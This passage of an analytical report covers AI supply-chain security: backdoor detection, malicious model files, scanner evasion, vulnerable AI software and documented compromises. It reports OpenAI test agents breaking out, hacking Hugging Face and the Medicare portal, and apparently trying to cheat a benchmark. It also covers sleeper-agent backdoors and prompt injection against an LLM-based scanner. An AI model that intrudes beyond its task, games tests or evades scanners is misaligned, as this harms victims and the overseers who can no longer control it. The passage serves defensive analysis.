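A detector can therefore perform very well in a trial where half the models are bad and still be wrong about nearly every model it flags in ordinary use. Its AUC does not show how many false alarms an agency would face, because AUC measures how well the detector ranks models, while the number of false alarms depends on the cut-off the agency chooses.

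A 1% error rate would mean more than 29,000 false alarms for a site like Hugging Face, which has nearly 3 million models, but only about one every five years for an agency that approves 20 models a year. The agency would have time to investigate each alarm properly, and it should, because rejecting every flagged model would mean giving up good ones. The trade publication AI News reports in *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* that Microsoft's scanner cannot repair a model, so the main remedy is to discard it.

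A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 1% to about 50% if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. But a clean model with an odd shortcut could set off false alarms in both. Evidence about the supplier would also help. If the agency has reason to think that one in 100 models from a source is bad, a single alarm is as likely to be right as wrong.

If a scanner recovers a suspected trigger that people can understand, the quickest way to check its alarm is to try that trigger on the model. A 2024 contest tested whether people could understand recovered triggers, using an image model with 16 backdoors, four of which were kept secret from competitors. The organisers showed the recovered triggers to 100 people and asked them to identify each from eight options. For the second-place entry, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 3% recognised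 an apple, which is below the rate expected from guessing.

If a model passes the scan, the same arithmetic lowers the chance that it is bad from one in 10,000 to about one in 990,000. That figure depends on the 99% catch rate, which applies only to backdoors like those in the scanner's trials. If an attacker knows the scanner and has trained the model to evade it, the catch rate could be close to zero, and the agency would learn almost nothing from a pass. An agency that approves a model based on a scan should therefore still restrict which files the model can read and which actions it can take.

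## Searches for flaws in model files, AI software and hardware

Malicious code in a model file should be easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because the file has to contain executable instructions and a scanner can look for them before anyone loads the model. Researchers and security companies have scanned millions of models this way. They have found many files that could carry malicious code, but very few that they could show were malicious.

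### How a saved model can run code

Engineers write most AI software in the programming language Python, and pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. Besides numbers, a model in memory has layers and settings, each of a type that some library defines. Pickle saves the model as a list of small instructions for rebuilding all this. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, a paper on a new scanner, describe how Python then works through the list in order, keeping the unfinished pieces in a stack. Most instructions do routine work, such as adding an item to a list. Others import a function from a library on the machine, or call that function with values from the file.

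A legitimate pickle file might call a function that turns a block of bytes into a table of weights. But a pickle file can call almost any function, including Python functions that pass commands to the operating system. If a malicious file does this, the command runs with all the permissions of the engineer who loaded the file. The model may still work normally afterward. The usual format of PyTorch, a very popular framework for building models, contains pickle data and carries the same risk.

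A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each table of weights, with its name, dimensions and position in the file. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so if an attacker writes code into the file, the loader treats it as more weights. A malformed file could still do harm through a bug in the loading program, but developers can fix such a bug, whereas the pickle format runs code by design.

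Safe formats also store less information. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that safetensors cannot save a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the state of an unfinished training run. The architecture usually comes from a library that the vendor already has. But if a model has an unusual design, its publisher may supply Python code with the weights, and running that code is as risky as loading a pickle file.

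Converting old files to the safe format can create a weakness too. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, had an automated service that converted models and proposed the new files to their owners. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to impersonate the service and propose changes to other people's models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

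The vendor of the ministry's assistant should still choose safetensors when it can.

### What scans of Hugging Face have found

In March 2024, Casey and colleagues examined 22,834 model files from 4,023 of the site's most downloaded repositories (folders that usually hold one model each). They classed 59% of the files as using unsafe formats. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in only 9.3% of them.

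The 59% and 9.3% figures cannot be compared directly, because Casey and colleagues counted files while Qin and colleagues counted repositories. The earlier study also included formats other than pickle, such as ONNX, where hidden code runs only if the user's own program extracts and executes it. Pickle is still common enough to matter. Qin and colleagues found it in models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, the most popular of which had 7.2 million downloads a month.

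A file in an unsafe format is usually harmless. To look for real attacks, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86, which they checked by hand. Of these, 72 had only opened and closed a connection to the machine they were running on, and the other 14 contained code that did not belong in a model.

Five of the 14 looked like experiments. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a boast. The other nine would have opened a connection to an outside computer and given whoever controlled it a command line on the victim's machine. All nine used the same code with different addresses, so they may have come from one person or from a template that several people copied. Casey and colleagues do not report any harm from the 14.

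Later searches covered more models. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested models from repositories last updated in 2025. Under an agreement with Hugging Face, the security company Protect AI scans the whole site, and its *4M Models Scanned* gives totals up to 1 April 2025. An earlier Protect AI count covered only models that use functions able to run arbitrary code.

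| Search | Number examined | Number reported | What the report covers | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 models | 14 | Malicious or test code, confirmed by hand | 1 in 930 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 models | 23 | Suspicious behaviour | 1 in 3,400 |
| Protect AI, earlier count | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 | Able to run arbitrary code | 1 in 120 |
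| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | "Unsafe/suspicious" issues | 1 in 27 |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, mainly because the searches counted different things. Protect AI's large figure includes anything its scanner flagged as unsafe or suspicious, and the company sells protection against such files. Only the 14 from 2024 are confirmed cases, and at least five of those were probably tests.

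Searches still find working malware. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a detector that monitors a model's behaviour while it runs. The researchers found four real malware samples and reported them to Hugging Face.

These rates are for models that anyone can upload. They do not measure how likely the vendor is to receive a malicious file, since most downloads go to a small number of well-known models. A spy targeting one ministry would also have little reason to post the file where every scanner could examine it.

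### How well the scanners work

According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone changes a repository, and warns users if it finds an unsafe file. It also runs PickleScan, which looks for dangerous functions in pickle files, and displays scan results from outside companies. In most cases the site labels a suspicious model but leaves it available, so users have to decide what the label means.

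Many labels are wrong. In the recent repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, the site had marked 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of a popular image-recognition model that uses a general-purpose Python function during loading. An attacker could use the same function, so a scanner that checks only function names cannot distinguish these harmless files from malicious ones.

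Qin and colleagues then ran three scanners on 706 harmless files and nine files built to test for attacks. PickleScan uses lists of both banned and approved functions. ModelScan, from Protect AI, relies mainly on a list of banned functions. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, accepts only functions on an approved list.

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged, among those scanned |
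|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These figures probably make the scanners look worse than they would on ordinary files, because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the harmless files. They still show that a short approved list lets few malicious files through but rejects nearly all harmless ones, while a ban list misses whatever its developers did not think of. Seven of the nine attack files could not be scanned by any of the three tools. PickleScan flagged the other two, ModelScan passed them as clean, and Fickling could not read them.

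Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the company uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face and none of the site's scanners detected it. Trail of Bits was promoting its own scanner, but *PickleBall* (2025) also shows that scanners can be evaded. The researchers wrote test programs that got past both a scanner that reads files and one that watches them load, and they told the scanners' makers. The risk is not limited to pickle files. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2026) explains that attackers can misuse the functions of TensorFlow, another framework, and that the sites' scanners miss some of the stealthier cases.

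In the best-known case, ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malware, found two models on Hugging Face in January 2025 that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" label. Each would have connected to an outside address and given that address's operator control of the victim's machine. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed the PickleScan scanner to recognise the method. Coordinated disclosure was quick here partly because one company ran the site and could change the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models were probably proofs of concept, partly because they did not imitate any popular model. They are good evidence that the checks had a gap, but not that anyone was using it to attack users.

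Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to reduce both kinds of error. It follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then gives a record of them to a language model, which judges whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones on average. The team also assembled the test, so others need to repeat the result. An attacker might also try to mislead the language model with text in the file, a form of prompt injection.

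As with backdoor scanners, most alarms are false when malware is rare, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious, about one in eight DITTO alarms would be correct. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate in the earlier test, fewer than one in 250 of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every malicious file.

A vendor can avoid much of this by restricting what a file may do when it loads. PickleBall is a loader that permits only certain functions, so an unexpected function cannot run even if scanners miss it. However, it refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' own evaluation, according to Qin and colleagues. Rejecting pickle files altogether is simpler and, by their figures, would exclude fewer than one in ten popular new repositories.

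None of these tools examines what the weights make a model do. If the open-weight model behind the ministry's assistant had a backdoor that hid documents about a shipyard, its file could pass every scan and carry a "safe" label.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Once the vendor has loaded a model, a serving framework receives questions and returns the answers. Many companies use NVIDIA's framework, Triton. In May 2025 the cloud security company Wiz told NVIDIA about a chain of vulnerabilities in Triton. One caused an error message to reveal an internal name, which an attacker could use, without logging in, to reach private memory and eventually take over the server. NVIDIA released a fixed version in early August, about 11 weeks after the report. An attacker who used the chain against the ministry's assistant could have stolen the model, read the analysts' questions or changed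 the answers.

For agent tools, delay in installing a patch can matter more than delay in releasing it. Langflow lets people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. In early 2025 the security company Horizon3.ai found that outsiders could run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The developers fixed this in version 1.3.0 at the end of March. Five weeks later, in early May, CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists only those that attackers are known to have used. Users who had not updated by then were still exposed to an attack that the new version prevented. Langflow has had other problems since, including a flaw in its file uploads that lets an attacker write files anywhere on the system (Sandle, 2026, *Langflow flaw*).

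CISA's catalogue is better evidence of danger than a scan, because it lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. It now includes vulnerabilities in several pieces of AI software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added seven vulnerabilities in September 2026, including one in LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from different companies, and one in Starlette, a toolkit for web services. An entry does not show how many organisations the attackers reached.

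Some flaws lie in how people name and find components. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that when a publisher deleted its account, somebody else could sometimes register the old name and put a different model at the same address. Any program that fetched the original model by name would then download the replacement. The researchers demonstrated this with models that Google and Microsoft offered in their own catalogues. They had reported the problem to Google in February, and Google began checking daily for models whose publishers had disappeared. Fetching a model by hash would protect against this substitution.

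### Chips, drivers and container tools

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine and put each in a container meant to isolate it from the others and from the machine's own files. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets programs in containers use the graphics processor. On 1 September 2024, the security company Wiz reported a vulnerability in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container break out and gain access to the whole machine. NVIDIA issued a patch on 26 September. Researchers at Trend Micro, another security company, later found that the patch was incomplete, and NVIDIA had to release a second one in February 2025. Until then, administrators who had installed the first patch could reasonably have believed that their systems were fixed, and scanners that compared version numbers would have marked them as fixed.

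In June 2025 the French security company Quarkslab reported two vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's driver for Linux, the operating system on most AI servers. Quarkslab showed that a program with no special permissions could use them to read and change the memory of the operating system's core. NVIDIA fixed them in October. An attacker would already have to be running a program on the machine, so these flaws would have been most useful for extending a smaller break-in.

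A fault in physical memory is harder to repair than one in software. Researchers at the University of Toronto found that rapidly reading certain rows of a graphics processor's memory could flip single bits in neighbouring rows. They demonstrated the attack, which they called GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA A6000. One flipped bit in the right place reduced an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The researchers told NVIDIA in January 2025, and in July the company advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but takes up some memory and can slow the processor by up to 10%.

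The attacker must be able to run programs on the same processor as the victim, so a ministry with its own machines faces much less risk than one that rents shared machines. Checks on model files do not detect the attack, because it changes the weights only after they are in memory and the file on disk still has the correct hash and a valid signature.

### Counting flaws from outside and inside

A buyer with dozens of AI suppliers cannot inspect each one's servers and drivers, but rating companies offer a similar check from the outside. In a study released on 10 November, one such company, Black Kite (2026), scanned 18,160 AI suppliers over the internet and found at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200 companies.

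Black Kite reached this figure by identifying the software version each system ran and comparing it with a list of known vulnerabilities. It did not test whether an attacker could exploit those vulnerabilities. In *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026), Black Kite's head of research, Ferhat Dikbiyik, explained that a supplier can repair an old version without changing its number, in which case Black Kite may still count it as vulnerable. He called each finding "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". eSecurity Planet's headline, *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026), left out that qualification.

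Black Kite checked one vulnerability, Rapid Reset, more closely. It lets an attacker knock a website offline, but only if the site has a certain feature switched on. Judging by version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to be exposed. When Black Kite tested for the feature, it could not get an answer for 880 of them, which were behind services that deliver web pages on their behalf. Of the other 2,022, fewer than half (963) were confirmed as exposed, and 1,059 had the feature switched off. Nobody knows whether the 34.2% would shrink as much, because Dikbiyik described no similar test for the other vulnerabilities and considered Rapid Reset a stricter case than most.

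Black Kite also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells ratings based on these scans and provides the continuous supplier monitoring that its study recommends. Six months earlier, Black Kite's *Just 58 CVEs Posed a Critical Supply Chain Threat* (2026) had argued that only 58 of more than 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025 were a real, exploitable threat to companies' supply chains. If so, a "critical" severity score is a poor guide to which suppliers are in danger.

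The 34.2% figure also lacks a comparison group. Nearly half of the suppliers with a known headcount had ten or fewer employees, and without a similar scan of small firms in other industries, readers cannot tell whether AI suppliers are any worse. Dikbiyik himself said the AI supply chain was failing in ordinary ways.

Scans from inside a company's systems can detect more, but their headline numbers need as much care. The cloud security company Orca found that 81.2% of companies running AI packages had at least one known vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026). But the average cloud application depends on 149 other pieces of software, according to data from the cloud monitoring company Datadog reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026). With so many dependencies,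 having at least one known vulnerability is close to normal.

Scanners can also easily count AI services exposed to the internet. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 such services in September 2026, only 2% of which had a login at the web server. Many were probably exposed by mistake, but some may be public on purpose or check users in another way. An attacker might be able to enter an open or unpatched service, but a scan cannot show that anyone has. A good result does not rule out a break-in either, because an intruder with a stolen password leaves the software's version numbers unchanged.

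Counts over time are also hard to interpret. The security company Kaspersky recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, according to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*. Critical ones rose only about fivefold, so their share fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth. Black Kite counted 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities in the whole of 2025, far more than Kaspersky's figures imply, so the two companies evidently define them differently. In ordinary software, Datadog found that the median number of serious vulnerabilities in a cloud workload rose from 4 in May 2026 to 16 in November, which it attributed to new AI models. If those models are finding old flaws faster, the software may be no weaker than before, though attackers now know more about it.

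A supplier can improve its score on most of these scans by always installing the newest version of everything, but it then risks installing a malicious version of a hijacked package before anyone has noticed the attack. Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running some software less than 24 hours after its release. It recommends a waiting period for new releases, since other users usually discover a hijacked package within a few hours. A ministry could reasonably require this waiting period in its contracts, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

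## Cases in which an AI supply chain was broken

Most of the well-documented attacks on AI supply chains began with a hijacked software package or a stolen key, methods attackers had already used against other software for years. The attacks differ more in how long the damage lasted and who discovered them first than in method.

### The Ultralytics library

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for recognising objects in images. On 4 December 2024 an attacker released a malicious version of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers download packages. According to *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security writer Schneier, the library had almost 60 million downloads.

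Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically, and its build scripts had a weakness that somebody had already reported. The attacker exploited it to make the project's own build system add malicious code to a release, without having to break into PyPI. The malicious code was added during the build, so a publisher's signature would not have exposed the change.

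Anyone who installed the compromised Ultralytics release also got XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Mining is easy to notice, and one user complained that the package was using 100% of a processor. Others saw that the code on PyPI did not match the project's public source code (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). According to the times in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first bad version was available for a little over 12 hours. A second appeared a few hours later and was available for one hour.

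The developers had not replaced every credential that the attacker might have copied. On 7 December the attacker used a stolen PyPI token, a code that lets a program publish without a password, to release two more bad versions without touching the build system. PyPI removed all four bad versions. Attestations, which are signed records of how a package was built, did not prevent the attack, but PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) credits them with making it easy to audit.

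*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) traces the original break-in to the build scripts, though HiddenLayer also investigated whether a malicious model had played a part. No government has publicly blamed a state, and stealing computing time to mine cryptocurrency looks like ordinary crime. But the same access would have let the attacker steal files instead. The compromise appears to be the 2024 case that the security agencies cite in their supply-chain guidance.

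### LiteLLM and its security scanner

LiteLLM, the program that passes requests to models from different companies, often runs on a server that holds the keys to several paid services. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. (The LiteLLM vulnerability that CISA listed in September is a separate matter.)

In *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's maintainers say they believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that they ran automatically on their own code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026) also linked the attack to Trivy that day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a post to a public mailing list for open-source security.

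The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other login secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. In the first version, it ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM. The second version, released 13 minutes later, included a file that Python runs every time it starts. Willison (2026), a software developer, warned that installing this version was therefore enough to trigger the malware. If the vendor of the ministry's document assistant had installed it, the attackers could have taken the keys to the storage that holds the ministry's documents while the assistant went on answering normally.

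The attackers were caught because a bug in their malware made it keep starting new copies of itself until the victim's computer crashed. Researchers at FutureSearch investigated one of these crashes and found the malware at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first bad version appeared, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Willison recounts that Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, had used Anthropic's model Claude to help him confirm it on a fresh copy of the package. Trend Micro, which sells security products, argues in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. This is speculation, but nothing in the accounts of the discovery contradicts it.

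LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with McMahon still being able to download one after the discovery at 69 minutes. Willison put the window at a few hours. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check for the malware, which implies a window of more than five hours. This longer window is the safer one to assume.

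PyPI quarantined the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a public advisory, lets automated tools recognise the bad versions. The maintainers replaced their credentials, hired Google's incident-response firm Mandiant and stopped all releases. Six days after the attack they published a clean version from a rebuilt system. They also compared earlier releases with the source code and posted a hash for each, so that users could check their copies.

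The attack did not affect users who had set their software to install one exact earlier version, including everyone who ran LiteLLM's official container image. Others may have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because another AI tool they used depended on LiteLLM. LiteLLM's notice gives no number of victims. Integrity360 attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had compromised another security tool days earlier, and doesn't link the group to a state.

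### A signed package and the November breaches

On 17 November 2026, two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python package for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. Hackaday (2026), drawing on an investigation by Wiz, reports that the attacker had apparently stolen a certificate and key for the internal service Microsoft uses to sign and publish its packages. The service rejected the attacker's first attempt because it came from an outside network address, but accepted a later one from an address that belonged to Microsoft.

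A buyer who checked only that the package came through Microsoft's publishing service would have accepted it. Recording the hash of an earlier version would have protected the buyer, as would waiting a day before installing anything new. Every malicious release in these cases whose removal time is known was taken down within 13 hours. Waiting does make detection harder for everyone else, since ordinary users raised the alarm in two of the three cases.

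The malicious versions were up for about an hour. The package normally has around 41,000 downloads a week, or about 240 an hour, though many come from automated systems. Like the LiteLLM malware, the code ran whenever Python started and collected login secrets. It sent them to a public web page that Wiz could also read. Most of the requests on the page came from the attacker's own machines and security companies, and three came from real victims, but the page kept only 50 requests, so the true number of victims may be higher. Microsoft has not explained how the attacker got the certificate, and Hackaday names no suspect.

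More serious breaches hit American intelligence and defence bodies that month. Intruders broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information, and a separate, minor intrusion affected the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command. People familiar with the first investigation told reporters that early signs pointed to China, but no official has named a culprit or published evidence. The intruders in these cases used an automated AI attack program called ARTEX. Nothing reported so far suggests that they got in through an AI supplier.

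### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Of the attacks in this section, this one had the largest potential reach, and no criminal or spy was behind it. The agents' task was to solve exercises from the ExploitGym test. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions on its servers, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack the site, so this would count as a control incident under the October 2026 practices.

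The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, including 14 in a public dataset on Hugging Face. They then uploaded a dataset of their own. The site's servers process datasets automatically, and weaknesses in that process let the agents' dataset run code on the servers. This resembles a serialisation attack, except that the victim was the repository rather than someone who downloaded from it.

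OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories. They also took a private file from a user's account.

For people who download models, it matters more whether the agents changed anything. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and describes the company's published software packages and container images as "verified clean". The second claim is firmer, because finding no evidence of tampering depends on how complete the records are. The agents did alter one private code repository and propose a change to it. Nobody accepted the change and it never reached a released product, though a spy with the same access might have waited longer before acting.

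The main break-in lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face detected it early that week and announced it on 16 July. It reported the attack to the police, promised to contact any partner or customer whose data was affected, and advised all users to replace their access tokens. By then it had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, even at weekends.

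Hugging Face's investigators worked from more than 17,000 recorded events. They tried to analyse these with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because real attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. The investigators instead used an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from going to another company.

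Hugging Face could establish that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off on OpenAI's network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also found one of OpenAI's server names and an outside storage account.

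OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It also told JFrog, which makes the product, about the vulnerabilities its agents had used, and began notifying the owners of other services. By 28 July it had counted four outside accounts on four services. Few victims of a cyber attack get such good evidence of who did it, and Hugging Face got it because the attacker kept records and came forward. If a foreign intelligence service had been running the agents, the investigation might have established only that an unknown AI was involved and which credentials were stolen.

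These dates make OpenAI's conduct look somewhat better than it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs of trouble that the company missed or did not act on. As early as 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents had used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file. On 27 June, staff investigated suspicious activity by agents on OpenAI's network and decided that the test could continue.

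Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. They took no payment, but METR (2026) discloses that they accepted free use of OpenAI's or other companies' models for their experiments, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Redwood Research adds that the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. Their report is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but the dates on which OpenAI learned of the attack come mainly from OpenAI. Hugging Face's account supports the last of these dates.

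### Twelve weeks to reach the Australian government

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website for Medicare statistics by then, and nobody had noticed. The website was not part of an AI supply chain, but the case is a useful comparison because OpenAI took much longer to tell the victim.

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian body and turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs. It found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records or personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

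Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and began to confirm the vulnerability after the weekend. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Australians learned of the incident in late September.

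The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, but it did know for at least 29. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but that he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

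| Case | From break-in to discovery | From discovery until the victim knew | From discovery to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first bad version | Under 13 hours | Hours at most | Hours at most |
| LiteLLM | 69 minutes | Hours at most | Same day |
| Hugging Face | 5 days at most | None, as it made the discovery | A few days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days at most | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks |

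OpenAI may have improved since. When one of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system around the start of October, the company reported it within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon attributed the quick report to live monitoring of models in training. The company had found the June breach by reviewing old records.

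A 29-day delay is also not unusual by the standards of Services Australia, the agency that received the email. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors found the agency had told the privacy regulator about 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches 50 or more days after learning of them. Those breaches were of another kind, often involving customers tricked into giving away their passwords, and telling a regulator is different from telling a victim whose server is still vulnerable. OpenAI's silence left the weakness in the portal open to anyone else who found it.

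### Why poisoned weights are missing from these cases

None of these attackers is known to have changed a model's weights. Even a fake OpenAI model page posted on Hugging Face in May 2026 caused harm through a script for loading the model, according to *Fake OpenAI privacy filter Hugging Face attack*, an online security guide.

Attackers may seldom bother with model weights. A stolen cloud key works at once, whatever model the victim uses, and the thief can tell that it works, advantages that someone who poisons training data can't count on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* supports this view from the Hugging Face case, where much of the attack relied on exposed credentials and only the attacker's speed and independence were new. FedScoop's *‘Ruthless prioritization’ needed in face of AI threats, says White House official* reports that Cheri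 Benedict, a White House adviser on supply-chain security, drew a similar lesson from the case and recommended "basic hygiene". A commentary published by CyberScoop on 12 October 2026 also argues that ordinary compromises dominate because they really are more common. Its author runs a supply-chain security firm, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

There is also a little direct evidence. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets and found no sign of a real attack.

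But the list of cases would look much the same if poisoned models were fairly common and almost nobody could detect them. An investigator can compare a suspicious package with its source code, look up when it appeared and find the address it sends stolen data to. None of these checks works on a poisoned model. If the ministry's assistant leaves out a document about a shipyard, the analyst will probably blame a poor search, and no alarm will flag the mistake as a possible attack.

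Suppose, for illustration, that 50 poisoned models are in use and victims discover only 1% of poisoned models. The chance that nobody has discovered any of the 50 would be about 60% (0.99^50), so the absence of known cases would be weak evidence that poisoning is rare. If victims discovered 20%, that chance would fall to about 1 in 70,000, and the absence of known cases would be nearly conclusive. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but the experiments with backdoor scanners suggest that it is low for the subtle backdoors a spy would want.

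Even ordinary break-ins at AI providers can stay hidden until someone tests for them. HD Moore, of the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts through services that pass customers' questions on to whichever company runs a suitable model most cheaply. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a working key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider, so if anyone later used the secret, Moore would know where it had leaked. According to Hackaday, he found that intruders had breached at least three providers and, from two of them, had stolen requests sent under a promise of no data retention. Customers could not have learned of these breaches from the providers' published incidents.

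Moore's method only partly applies to model weights, because a backdoor may not steal anything. The ministry could still adapt it by placing documents on many sensitive subjects in the archive. Staff could then ask the assistant for them at irregular intervals, in an analyst's ordinary words, and investigate whenever one failed to appear. This would catch omissions only on the subjects they thought to include, and bad searches would cause most of the failures, but a record of the results could reveal a pattern.

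## Government tests of foreign models and the exclusion of suppliers

In the known attacks on AI supply chains, outsiders broke into suppliers that had no wish to harm their customers. Governments also worry about suppliers that are hostile or that a hostile state could force to cooperate. If that is the main danger, a buyer should find out who controls the supplier before examining the product.

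The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes this view of Chinese models in a November 2026 report written with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committee thinks models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Companies already do this. The maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, built its own model on top of a Chinese one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The vendor of the ministry's document assistant could have done the same.

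### What NIST's centre has tested

NIST's AI centre, which was still called CAISI at the time, has evaluated a series of Chinese models since 2025.

| Date | Model and developer | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Much easier to hijack and to talk into malicious requests than US models |
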